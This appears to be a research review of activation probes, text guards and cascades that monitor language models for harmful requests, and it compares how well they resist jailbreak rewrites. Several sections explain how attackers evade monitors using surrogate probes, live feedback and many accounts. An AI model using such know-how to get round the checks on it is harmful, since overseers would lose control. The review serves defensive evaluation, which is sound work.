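*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four automated judges of this kind did little better than chance on average, and that they sometimes agreed almost unanimously while being wrong. The paper collected human labels for 6,642 replies that four open models gave to harmful requests, most of which used standard jailbreak methods. It then compared the judges with the human labels, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

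The test was unusually hard, however. Another automated judge had already rated all 6,642 replies harmful, so the sample left out obvious refusals and other easy cases. People considered only 1,437 of the replies harmful. Google's judge may also be more reliable because it can compare each reply with an unprotected model's answer, but Kramár and colleagues don't report how often people agree with it.

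Flash's results help estimate how much the judge's errors could have inflated the probe's miss rate. Suppose all 89 rewrites that Flash let through were actually harmless, and the selected probe let the same 89 through. The probe would still have missed 94 of the remaining 342, or 27%, three times its miss rate on the original requests. This isn't a strict lower limit, because Flash sometimes flags harmless security questions and may have flagged some harmless rewrites too. Still, the judge would have to be wrong very often to account for the whole increase.

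Automated scoring can also mislead the search for better attacks. In early runs, AlphaEvolve produced rewrites so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the scoring program counted the missing replies as successes until the researchers changed it to count them as failures. A search could exploit a judge's mistakes in the same way, and these would be harder to notice than a crashed server. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that some popular attacks owed much of their apparent success to replies that judges had wrongly rated harmful. Part of the rewriting instructions' improvement from 20% to 26% could have a similar cause.

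All the rewrites in the test are stories, so the results don't show how the probes would handle a plain paraphrase or a translation. The probes also read only the user's input. A probe on the model's reply might catch some of the attacks they missed, since the judge had found the replies to those attacks harmful.

Outsiders can't repeat the exact test, because Google has not released the instructions it gave the rewriting model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tests attention, maximum and neural-network pooling on three open models, but on existing collections of attacks rather than new rewrites of the same requests.

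## Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Gemini wrote each of its stories in a single attempt, without adjusting it to the probe. An attacker who can first test rewrites on a surrogate has an easier job, because they can discard the ones that fail there before trying the real monitor.

A surrogate for a probe is rarely an exact copy, because the attacker usually has to train it on different examples. A rewrite that fools the surrogate may therefore not fool the real probe.

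### Why one probe predicts another

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proved a result about linear classifiers that helps explain why adversarial directions often transfer. When linear classifiers can perfectly separate a set of harmful and harmless activations, the max-margin classifier is the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Its weights point from a weighted average of some harmless activations to a weighted average of some harmful ones.

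Any other linear classifier that labels the whole set correctly scores every harmful activation above zero and every harmless one below zero, so it also scores the harmful average above the harmless average. Because all such classifiers are linear, moving any activation in the direction from the harmful average to the harmless average lowers its score on every one of them.

Two developers rarely train on the same examples, so Charles and colleagues extended the result to independent samples from the same source. If both classifiers label most of their own training examples correctly and confidently, and the samples are large enough, a single direction very probably works against both classifiers for a large share of the examples.

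The theorem guarantees only that a shared direction exists. The paper also gives an example of two classifiers for which moving straight against the weights of one never changes the output of the other. Someone who rewords text also can't move an activation in whatever direction they like.

How well a rewrite transfers from the surrogate to the real probe depends on the angle between their weights. Suppose the two sets of weights have equal length, and a rewrite shifts an activation directly against the surrogate's weights. If the angle is 30°, the real score falls by 87% as much as the surrogate's. At 60° it falls by half as much, and the attacker can compensate by keeping only rewrites that lower the surrogate's score by twice the drop needed on the real probe. At 89° it falls by less than 2% as much, so the surrogate is nearly useless.

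### Testing monitors with a surrogate

Aremu and colleagues measured this effect by modifying their automated search. The original search rewrote the text in front of a request until the model complied, and the modified one continued until a surrogate monitor also let the reply pass. They used a second, independently trained probe as the surrogate for the ordinary probe, and a smaller version of Qwen3Guard as the surrogate for both text guards. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each real monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

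| Monitor | Search without a surrogate | Search with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Secret-key monitor | 68% | 37% |

The ordinary probe did better than both text guards when the attacker had no surrogate, but it did worst when the attacker had one, catching 7% of harmful replies instead of 25%. Aremu and colleagues attribute this to any retrained probe finding much the same direction, which fits the theorem.

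This attack required the weights of the guarded model, Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download. Outsiders can't read the activations of Gemini or Claude, so they would have to train a surrogate on another model. The 93% result therefore applies mainly to companies that run openly available models.

The figures for the text guards probably understate the danger, because an attacker could have downloaded the exact guard instead of a smaller relative. The table also doesn't show that a surrogate makes text guards harder to evade, since an attacker can always ignore the surrogate. The miss rates may be lower because the two searches produced different sets of replies.

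### A monitor with a secret key

An ordinary probe uses a direction that the language model already has, so other people can find it too. Aremu and colleagues instead choose a direction at random, keep it secret and train the language model to use it. They call the method activation watermarking, and it has four steps:

1. The provider uses a secret key to generate a random vector, w, with as many numbers as an activation. At this point w has nothing to do with harm.
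2. The provider fine-tunes the language model on examples of harmful and harmless replies. The training pulls activations towards w in harmful replies and away from it in harmless ones.
3. When the model answers a user, the monitor measures how closely each token's activation points along w and combines the results into a score.
4. The provider sets the threshold in advance, at the score that only 1% of a separate set of harmless replies exceed.

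The measure in the third step is the cosine similarity between w and hₜ, the activation of token t:

cₜ = w·hₜ / (‖w‖ ‖hₜ‖)

The fine-tuning minimises a sum over the tokens of each reply:

harmful reply: Σ (Dₜ − λuₜcₜ)

harmless reply: Σ (Dₜ + λuₜcₜ)

Dₜ measures how much the model's next-token prediction differs from the original model's, so this term penalizes changes to what the model writes. The constant λ sets how strongly the training pulls on the activations. The weight uₜ rises from 0 to 1. In harmful replies, it starts rising where the harmful content begins.

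The monitor's score also gives later tokens more weight, because harmful replies tend to become more explicit as they go on:

score = Σ t·cₜ / Σ t

For example, if a reply has four tokens with cosine similarities of −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 3.0 and the weights add up to 10, so the score is 0.30. A plain average would be 0.20.

An attacker who knows the whole method except the key can fine-tune a copy of the model with a different key and use it as a surrogate. But in a space of more than 3,500 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so lowering the score along the surrogate's direction has almost no effect on the score along the real one. This protection depends on keeping the real direction secret, since *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) points out that attackers with gradients have beaten defences that use thousands of dimensions.

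### How much the key helps

In the surrogate test, the secret-key monitor missed 37% of harmful replies on average, less than half the rate of any other monitor. Its miss rate ranged from 24% to 59%, depending on which two keys Aremu and colleagues paired.

However, the secret-key monitor missed more than 37% of some other attacks. It missed 68% when the search used no surrogate, 67% of nested-fiction attacks, and 46% of those with codes or altered spelling, though only 34% of translated ones. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so it is fairer to compare the secret-key monitor's 68% with the ordinary probe's 93%, which is still a real improvement but a much smaller one.

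The fall in the miss rate from 68% to 37% is also puzzling. If a surrogate with the wrong key gives the attacker no useful information, the rate should stay about the same. Aremu and colleagues attribute the fall to rewrites not transferring between keys, but that explains only why the surrogate didn't help, not why the attacker did worse with it. Perhaps searching with a surrogate produced more explicit replies, which are easier to detect with any key.

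They also tested a more determined attacker, who kept only rewrites that evaded four surrogates with different keys. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 (1.6%) passed all four, and 6 of those 16 (0.6% of the original candidates) also evaded a fifth key not used in the search. If each candidate had an independent 37% chance of evading each key, about 1.9% would pass the first four, and 37% of those would evade the fifth. The results are close to both figures, so using more surrogates doesn't seem to help the attacker evade a new key.

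The test included only 16 rewrites, though, so the true rate against the fifth key could be anywhere from 18% to 61%. Aremu and colleagues suspect that some harmful replies produce a weak signal under every key, for instance because they tell a story or contain only a little harmful material. If so, passing four keys should make a rewrite more likely to pass a fifth, and a larger test might show this.

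The 0.6% success rate also understates the risk. The attacker tests the candidates in private and filters out the 984 failures, so the provider sees only 16 messages, and more than a third of them succeed.

A surrogate built on a different language model was less useful. Aremu and colleagues created attacks using Mistral-7B and its own key, then sent them to Qwen. The original Qwen model, which had no monitor, gave harmful replies to 12% to 32% of these attacks, depending on the type. On the fine-tuned version with the monitor, 0.2% to 13% drew a harmful reply and escaped detection, and translation attacks succeeded most often. Part of this drop may have come from the fine-tuned model complying less often, rather than from the monitor.

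Unlike an ordinary probe, this monitor requires changing the language model, which slightly reduces the model's abilities. Across seven benchmarks, the largest drop was on a programming test, from 82.3% to 80.1%. Scores on two mathematics tests fell by 1.7 and 1.3 percentage points, and scores on two broader reasoning tests barely changed. If the key leaked, the provider would have to fine-tune the model again with a new key.

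The main gap in the evidence is that no attacker in these tests could query the deployed detector. If a service tells users when a classifier fires, an attacker without the key can submit different rewrites and note which ones pass. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers must test defences against attackers who adapt. It reports that two defences that relied on secret information failed such tests, though they were a different kind of defence.

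### How much an attacker learns from feedback

The evidence on live feedback is mixed. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) reports that a probe for high-stakes conversations missed 8% of the strongest attacking model's inputs before feedback and 64% later. But one weaker model gained nothing, and results varied widely between runs.

Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, dropped their iterative attacker because feedback didn't help it. They had compared ten successive attempts with ten fresh starts, whose success they estimated from first attempts alone. If M out of N first attempts at a request succeed, the chance that at least one of T fresh starts succeeds is

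1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ

If 4 of 20 first attempts at a request succeed, ten fresh starts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, so feedback can improve little on simple repetition. Feedback could help more on requests where every first attempt failed, since repetition has no chance of success on those under the formula. But any gains there were too small to make up for losses on other requests.

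If anything, the formula underestimates how often repeated attempts succeed. A request with a true success rate of 2% has about a two-in-three chance of showing no successes in 20 attempts. The formula then puts the chance of at least one success in ten fresh starts at zero, when the true chance is 18%. Correcting for this would make feedback look even less useful.

The result was probably poor partly because the feedback consisted of two yes-or-no answers, which give little indication of what to change. An attacking model may also persist with a bad idea that it would drop if it started over. Showing the model successful and failed attempts from other runs made it only negligibly better than repetition.

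Feedback was more useful when the researchers combined it across many requests, which is how AlphaEvolve improved the rewriting instructions. Some weaknesses are evidently common to many requests and easier to find from hundreds of results than from ten attempts at one request. With the improved instructions, fresh starts still beat successive attempts.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found a similar limit with monitors that read text. An attacking model edited stored records of AI agents' harmful behaviour that a monitor had flagged. It had up to five attempts at each record, and after each failure it learned where and why the monitor had flagged the record. No attempt after the second succeeded. Against one monitor, the model appeared to evade detection on 8 of 40 records involving planted instructions, but its edits had removed the harmful instruction from 3 of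 them, leaving 5 successes. The attacking model was fairly small and could only edit existing records, so these results are weak evidence of how a stronger attacker working with a live agent would perform.

People who work for days may learn more from feedback than a model does in ten attempts. Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack the cascade they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one serious weakness, a method that drew detailed harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions. No method worked on all eight. This is a strong result, but the cascade includes a text classifier, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would do alone.

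The successful method took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace. An ordinary user of a live service could expect to lose access well before making that many.

### When a flag ends access

Suppose 20% of an attacker's attempts go unflagged, every unflagged attempt gets harmful help, and the first flag ends the attacker's access. The first attempt then decides the outcome, and the attacker succeeds 20% of the time. With ten accounts, the attacker fails only if the monitor flags the first attempt on every one of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is

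1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or about 89%. Allowing each account several flags before a ban has the same effect as giving the attacker more accounts. What matters is the total number of flags that would use up all of the attacker's access. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

| Attempts that go unflagged | 1 flag | 3 flags | 10 flags | 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | nearly 100% |
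| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

Bans therefore help most when the monitor already catches nearly everything. If the monitor misses 20% of attacks, an attacker with ten accounts will probably succeed, but if it misses only 0.1%, even 100 accounts probably aren't enough.

The model's refusals lower these figures somewhat. If it refuses half of the unflagged attempts and the attacker can try again after a refusal, then 10% of attempts succeed, 10% are refused, and 80% are flagged and end access. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%, with one account and 69% with ten.

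The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A fixed monitor that reads only the message gives the same verdict every time, so sending one message from ten accounts leaves the chance of success at 20%. To improve the odds, the attacker needs a different rewrite for each account. One reason Kramár and colleagues give for not randomising a monitor's individual decisions is that an attacker could then resend the same message until it passed. The secret-key monitor avoids this problem because only the choice of key is random.

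Requests also differ in difficulty. If rewrites of half the requests go unflagged 40% of the time and rewrites of the other half are always flagged, the average is still 20%, but an attacker with ten accounts succeeds on only about 50% of requests. A provider that recognises that one person owns the accounts can lower this success rate further by banning them together.

Other departures from independence favour the attacker. An attacker who needs eight answers from one account without a single flag would succeed about 1 time in 390,000 if each attempt had an independent 20% chance. But a rewriting method that works for one question may work for the other seven, which makes the real chance much higher.

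Well-funded attackers can get many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and a network in which new accounts replaced banned ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. The companies were allegedly copying Claude's abilities. Most of their requests probably looked harmless, so their accounts may have lasted longer than accounts sending requests about weapons would. A person acting alone would also find it harder to get thousands of accounts.

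Each failed attempt gives the provider evidence, even if the attacker has spare accounts. The British government's AI Security Institute notes that automated searches against a live monitor cause many flags, and recommends checking for patterns across interactions as well as checking each one. Anthropic already combines its classifiers with access controls and offline monitoring. A search on a private surrogate causes no flags, so these measures can't detect it until the attacker starts sending the results to the provider's model.

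## Defences and what they recover

Since a provider can't detect a search on a private surrogate, it has to make its own monitoring harder to evade. It can train the probe on more varied text, change which token the probe reads, add a second monitor behind the probe, or review an account's messages together. None of these requires changing the language model, as the secret-key monitor does.

### Training on varied text

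In augmentation, a developer adds altered copies of the training examples so that the probe can't rely on whatever the alterations change. Kumar tried this on the deception probes that had failed on pirate talk and verse. Kumar trained new probes on plain answers plus answers in four styles (pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic). The table compares their AUROCs on four other styles with those of probes trained only on plain answers at the same layer.

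| Unseen style | 4B, plain training | 4B, four styles added | 27B, plain training | 27B, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The gain from augmentation is about 0.06 at both sizes. This is a real improvement, because it removes about three-quarters of the ranking errors.

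Four unseen styles probably can't represent an attacker's choice. An attacker would use whichever style works best, so the result for sarcasm matters more than the mean. Kumar gives AUROCs, but we can estimate recall by assuming that honest and dishonest answers have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width. On that assumption, augmentation raises the 27B probe's recall on sarcastic answers from about 12% to 41% at a 1% false positive rate.

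Augmentation may also work best on styles that resemble the added ones. Shakespearean English is similar to verse and pirate talk, and its AUROC rose almost to 1. Sarcasm, which often states the opposite of what it means, isn't much like any of the four added styles. All eight styles also came from the same source, a short instruction that Kumar wrote. Kumar's test didn't include stories or translations, which are further from the training data than any of the eight styles.

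To defend against typing errors, David and colleagues retrained their single-token linear probe on augmented messages, each with at least one random error near the end, drawn from four kinds. They tested it on their fixed set of errors, which included one kind absent from the training. Recall at 1% false positives rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering 70% of the recall lost to the errors, and recall on clean text did not fall.

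After retraining on augmented data, the probe still missed some harmful messages containing errors it had trained on. When the only change was a slash in place of the final full stop, it caught 93.8% of harmful messages, no more than with the whole set of errors. David and colleagues didn't test the retrained probe on rewording or on typos spread through the whole message.

### Reading the activation after the message

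A typo's effect on the activations mostly fades within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads a later token should be little affected. If the typo is at the end of the message, the probe has no later token to read. David and colleagues therefore add some text after the message and remove it once the probe has read it.

This relies on the cache, a store of intermediate results that a language model keeps for every token it has processed. The model needs these results to process later tokens, and keeping them saves it from rereading the whole conversation each time it writes a word. The method has four steps:

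1. The model reads the user's message as usual and fills the cache.
2. The server opens a branch of the cache and adds a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens. The model processes only these new tokens.
3. The probe reads the activation of the last added token.
4. The server discards the branch, and the model writes its reply from the original cache.

The added text, which the user never sees, is removed before the model starts to write, so the reply is the same as it would have been without the probe.

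A probe trained to read this new position raised recall from 85.4% to 98.7% on messages with errors near the end, and from 97.4% to 99.3% on clean text. David and colleagues got the best results by marking the added text as a system message. When they made it part of the user's message instead, typing errors rotated the activation about twice as far.

The extra time and computation are small but not negligible. The added text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request. It increased the time for a batch of 32 short messages by 71 milliseconds, from a base of 201 (about 35%), and for a batch of long ones by 135, from a base of 4,152 (about 3%). By Cunningham and colleagues' rule for estimating computation, running 30 tokens through this 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as running 60 through a 4-billion-parameter text guard. The method therefore needs much less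 computation than a guard on long messages, but not on very short ones.

The results are weaker on unfamiliar data. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, the added text raised average recall on clean messages from 38.9% to 47.2%, so the probe still missed more than half of the harmful ones. Typing errors then lowered recall by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points without the added text. In both cases, the probe lost about 9% of the harmful messages it had been catching. Its near-immunity to typos on familiar data didn't carry over, perhaps because more messages score close to the threshold when the data is new.

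David and colleagues tested this defence only on errors near the end of the message. It may work less well when an attacker rewords the whole request, because the activation at the end of the added text must still depend on the message for the probe to detect harm. Distance weakens the effect of an error at one token, but a story that replaces every word of the request changes everything in the message that the later activation depends on.

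### Asking the model to classify the message

The text added after a message can also instruct the model to classify that message. Wang and colleagues found that language models recognised harmful prompts well when asked about them, while probes on the same models did badly. The instruction may lead the model to compute something closer to the judgment it would give if asked, which the probe can read before the model generates any output.

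David and Fomin tested which part of such an instruction helps. They compared several texts of similar length: an irrelevant fact, an instruction to read the message carefully, an instruction to classify it using the meaningless labels A and B, and an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign. They evaluated a linear probe on the last added token with leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with no added text.

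| Added text | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Gemma | Recall at 1% false positives, Llama | Recall at 1% false positives, Qwen | Recall at 1% false positives, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

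The format of the instruction affects AUROC more than the criterion it names does. Asking for a classification raised AUROC by up to about 4 points, and meaningless labels did about as well as real ones. This makes it less likely that the probe was only responding to the word "malicious" in the instruction.

At a strict threshold, however, the criterion matters a lot. On Llama, naming the real classes raised recall by 19.6 points, while the meaningless labels lowered it by 8.4. On HarmBench, for example, both instructions raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.90 or more, but recall rose from 24% to 45% with the real labels and fell to 5% with the meaningless ones. David and Fomin therefore advise developers to name the real classes. They also caution that recall at a single strict threshold is a noisy measure, though the real labels beat the meaningless ones on all nine datasets for both Llama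 and Gemma.

The paper's explanation for the gain on Gemma is that a classification instruction makes the directions separating malicious from harmless prompts more similar across datasets. The average angle between these directions was about 80° without added text and about 26° with the instruction, so a probe trained on some datasets worked better on others. This doesn't explain the gain on Llama, where a direction found on some datasets already transferred well to the rest without added text.

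Adding text also helps probes that pool the whole message instead of reading one token. David and Fomin tried four such designs, and the added text improved AUROC in 110 of 120 combinations of design, model, layer and text. The best text varied with the design, so a developer would have to test several.

Even the best instruction missed a large share of attacks. With the real labels, average recall at 1% false positives was 51% on Llama, 42% on Gemma and 35% on Qwen. The test data closest to disguised requests was WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written to get around safeguards. Recall there rose from 18% to 43% on Llama and from 8% to 35% on Gemma. David and Fomin didn't reword requests that the probe had caught, so the effect on deliberate rewrites is unknown. The method seems promising for rewrites that the model can interpret correctly, since it relies on the model's ability to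 classify a message as a whole.

### Sending uncertain cases to a text guard

A cascade accepts that the probe will be unsure about some messages and passes those to a slower, more capable monitor. Kramár and colleagues built one from their selected probe and a Gemini text guard, using two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the message passes.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the text guard decides.
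- If the score is τ₂ or higher, the cascade flags the message.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more messages to the guard, which raises the cost. When about 8% of inputs went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost roughly 1/50 as much as running Flash on every message was enough to beat Flash. Sending more messages to the guard eventually made the results worse, because the probe was more accurate than the guard on messages to which it gave extreme scores. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

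None of this says much about rewrites, which make up only 1/57 of the weighted error. Kramár and colleagues themselves say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The structure of a cascade suggests why:

miss rate = (share of attacks scoring τ₁ or lower) + (share scoring between τ₁ and τ₂) × (guard's miss rate on those)

The first term doesn't depend on the guard. If the probe scores a rewrite as clearly harmless, the rewrite never reaches the guard, so even a perfect guard wouldn't help.

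Used alone, the selected probe missed 183 of the 431 rewrites, and Flash missed 89. Suppose a cascade keeps all the probe's alarms and sends Flash only the unflagged messages with high enough probe scores. If all 183 rewrites the probe missed reached Flash, the cascade would miss at most 89, or 21%. If none reached Flash, it would miss all 183, or 42%.

A provider can lower τ₁ to send more rewrites to the guard, which gives cascades an advantage over a probe alone. To catch a typical translated attack that their probe missed, Aremu and colleagues would have had to flag about 8% of harmless messages. Having a text guard check that many is practical, since Kramár and colleagues' cascade sent on about the same share. By the same calculation, sending the guard a typical missed attack in nested fiction would also mean sending it about 15% of harmless messages. The guard must then detect the attack,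 and the best guard in those tests missed 39% of the translated attacks and 77% of those in nested fiction.

An attacker with a surrogate can aim for scores below τ₁, which makes the first term larger. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) argues that, in general, a cascade makes more errors than its final stage alone if the earlier stages are less accurate than the final stage on the inputs they settle.

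The second stage doesn't have to be a text guard. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a cascade out of a single classifier that reads z, the message's average activation. Its score is a sum that can stop early:

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, for k = 2 to 5

The first part, b + w·z, is an ordinary linear probe. The later terms, with learned numbers λₖᵣ and vectors uₖᵣ, let the score depend on combinations of numbers in the activation, such as two that might indicate harm only when both are high. The classifier computes the linear part first and stops if the result is clearly harmful or harmless. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again.

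Stopping early was nearly as accurate as always computing all the terms, and on average it used only slightly more weights than a linear probe has. But even the full classifier was only a little better than a linear probe. On WildGuardMix, a large collection of prompts that includes many written to deceive safeguards, the probe's F1 score was 83 to 88 out of 100 across four models, and the full classifier's was 0.04 to 1.35 points higher. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. If the linear part confidently scores a disguised request as harmless, the later terms are not computed, just as a cascade would not pass that request to its text guard. The later terms also use the same average activation, so they can't recover a short harmful passage that the averaging has diluted.

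### Anthropic's cascade

The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduces one weakness of the Gemini design, which reads only the user's input. Anthropic's probe reads the whole exchange and updates its score as the model writes, so a rewritten prompt that looks harmless can still trigger the probe once the reply begins to give harmful help.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score combines both:

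final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The final score for an escalated case combines the scores of both monitors. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. During the trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Only about one escalation in 110 would have led to a refusal, so the probe can be far more sensitive than if each of its alarms blocked a user.

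Combining the probe's score with the text classifier's works because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests with human attackers, the probe's scores agreed less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the text classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. A cascade of the two did better than the text classifier alone, using about 1/100 of the compute. However, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the combined score on the same exchanges they used to measure it, which slightly inflates the result. The attackers also hadn't been trying to beat this probe.

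The tests with human attackers are better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ran them on four systems in turn and counted a weakness as high-risk if a single method got harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output (older system) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% |
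| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% |

The cascade with the probe has the lowest rate of weaknesses, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If its true rate were the same as that of the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would turn up one weakness or none about 48% of the time, and even at the older system's rate they would do so about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards, the questions and the protected model between some of the tests. The results are good evidence that replacing the first text classifier with a probe did not greatly harm security, but weak evidence that the change improved it.

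The system needs about an eighth of the computation of the cascade of text classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version of these safeguards. The probe also performs better than earlier ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that linear probes matched a text classifier about 2% of the size of the guarded model. The newer probe, which combines activations from every layer, almost matched the Haiku classifier on the 7,000 stored exchanges, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

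The human attackers were free to reword, translate and invent stories, so this system has faced more varied rewrites than any other defence described here. But Cunningham and colleagues don't break down the results by type of attack. They report that experts outside the reward programme completely broke the cascade of text classifiers, using methods that worked on all the target questions. This took a lot of effort and automated tools, which suggests that the number of weaknesses found depends heavily on who searches for them.

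### Retraining on attacks that got through

A provider can also collect successful attacks and train on them, which suits probes because they are quick to retrain. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes without any rewrites, so the selected probe's 42.5% miss rate doesn't show how many of Gemini's stories it would have missed after training on others.

The available evidence on repeated updates comes from text guards. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that picks out prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. On new types of jailbreak, the guard reached its best detection rate after 2 to 38 small updates, with a median of 2, and kept its accuracy on familiar prompts. Such quick recovery limits how long a jailbreak template stays useful, but a fluent paraphrase may not look unusual enough for the guard to pick out.

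A failure has to be detected before it can be fixed, and the second stage of a cascade can't detect attacks that the probe scored as clearly harmless, because it never receives them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in commercial use that searches its live traffic for new disguises and new kinds of harm, then trains on examples generated from them. The current guard also helps to filter those examples, so the next version could inherit some of its blind spots. A provider can reduce this risk by having people, or an unrelated monitor, check a random sample of the traffic that passed.

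Attackers can also influence a monitor that learns from live traffic. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) notes that researchers have corrupted the update process of jailbreak classifiers by feeding it misleading data.

Probes need maintenance even if attackers never change their methods, because updating the language model changes its activations. This seems easier to handle than changes in attackers' methods. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examined 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and model update. In all 111 cases selected for repair, realigning the new activations with the old ones restored the probe's performance without new labels or retraining. The repaired probe keeps its old weaknesses to rewording.

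### Reviewing accounts instead of messages

All these defences judge one message or conversation at a time. Someone who needs help with a weapon usually needs many answers, so a provider can also look for a pattern across an account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studied attackers who split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. In the simplest defence, a language model reads a window of the user's most recent messages, up to about 100. This worked well when most of those messages were harmful, but an attacker can fill the window with harmless questions.

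A second defence keeps a short list of each user's most suspicious messages, however old, and uses a language model to check whether they form a pattern. A harmless question can displace a message from this list only if it scores as more suspicious, so the defence kept some ability to identify attackers who had mixed in many harmless questions.

A probe that ranks rewrites well but misses them at a strict threshold could still be useful for making such a list. Suppose a user sends 10 translated attacks and 90 harmless messages, and each attack outscores 92% of the harmless messages. None of the attacks would trigger an alarm at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. But only about seven harmless messages would outscore them, so a list of the 20 highest-scoring messages would contain all ten attacks. The language model reviewing the list would still have to understand the translations,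 and rewrites that score like ordinary messages would not make the list.

Reviewing accounts also works less well when an attacker spreads messages across many accounts, because each holds only a few. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitors that look for coordinated groups of accounts, though the groups were copying a model's abilities rather than seeking harmful help. Weekly detection fell from 80% to 31% against one attacker who knew which statistic the monitor used.
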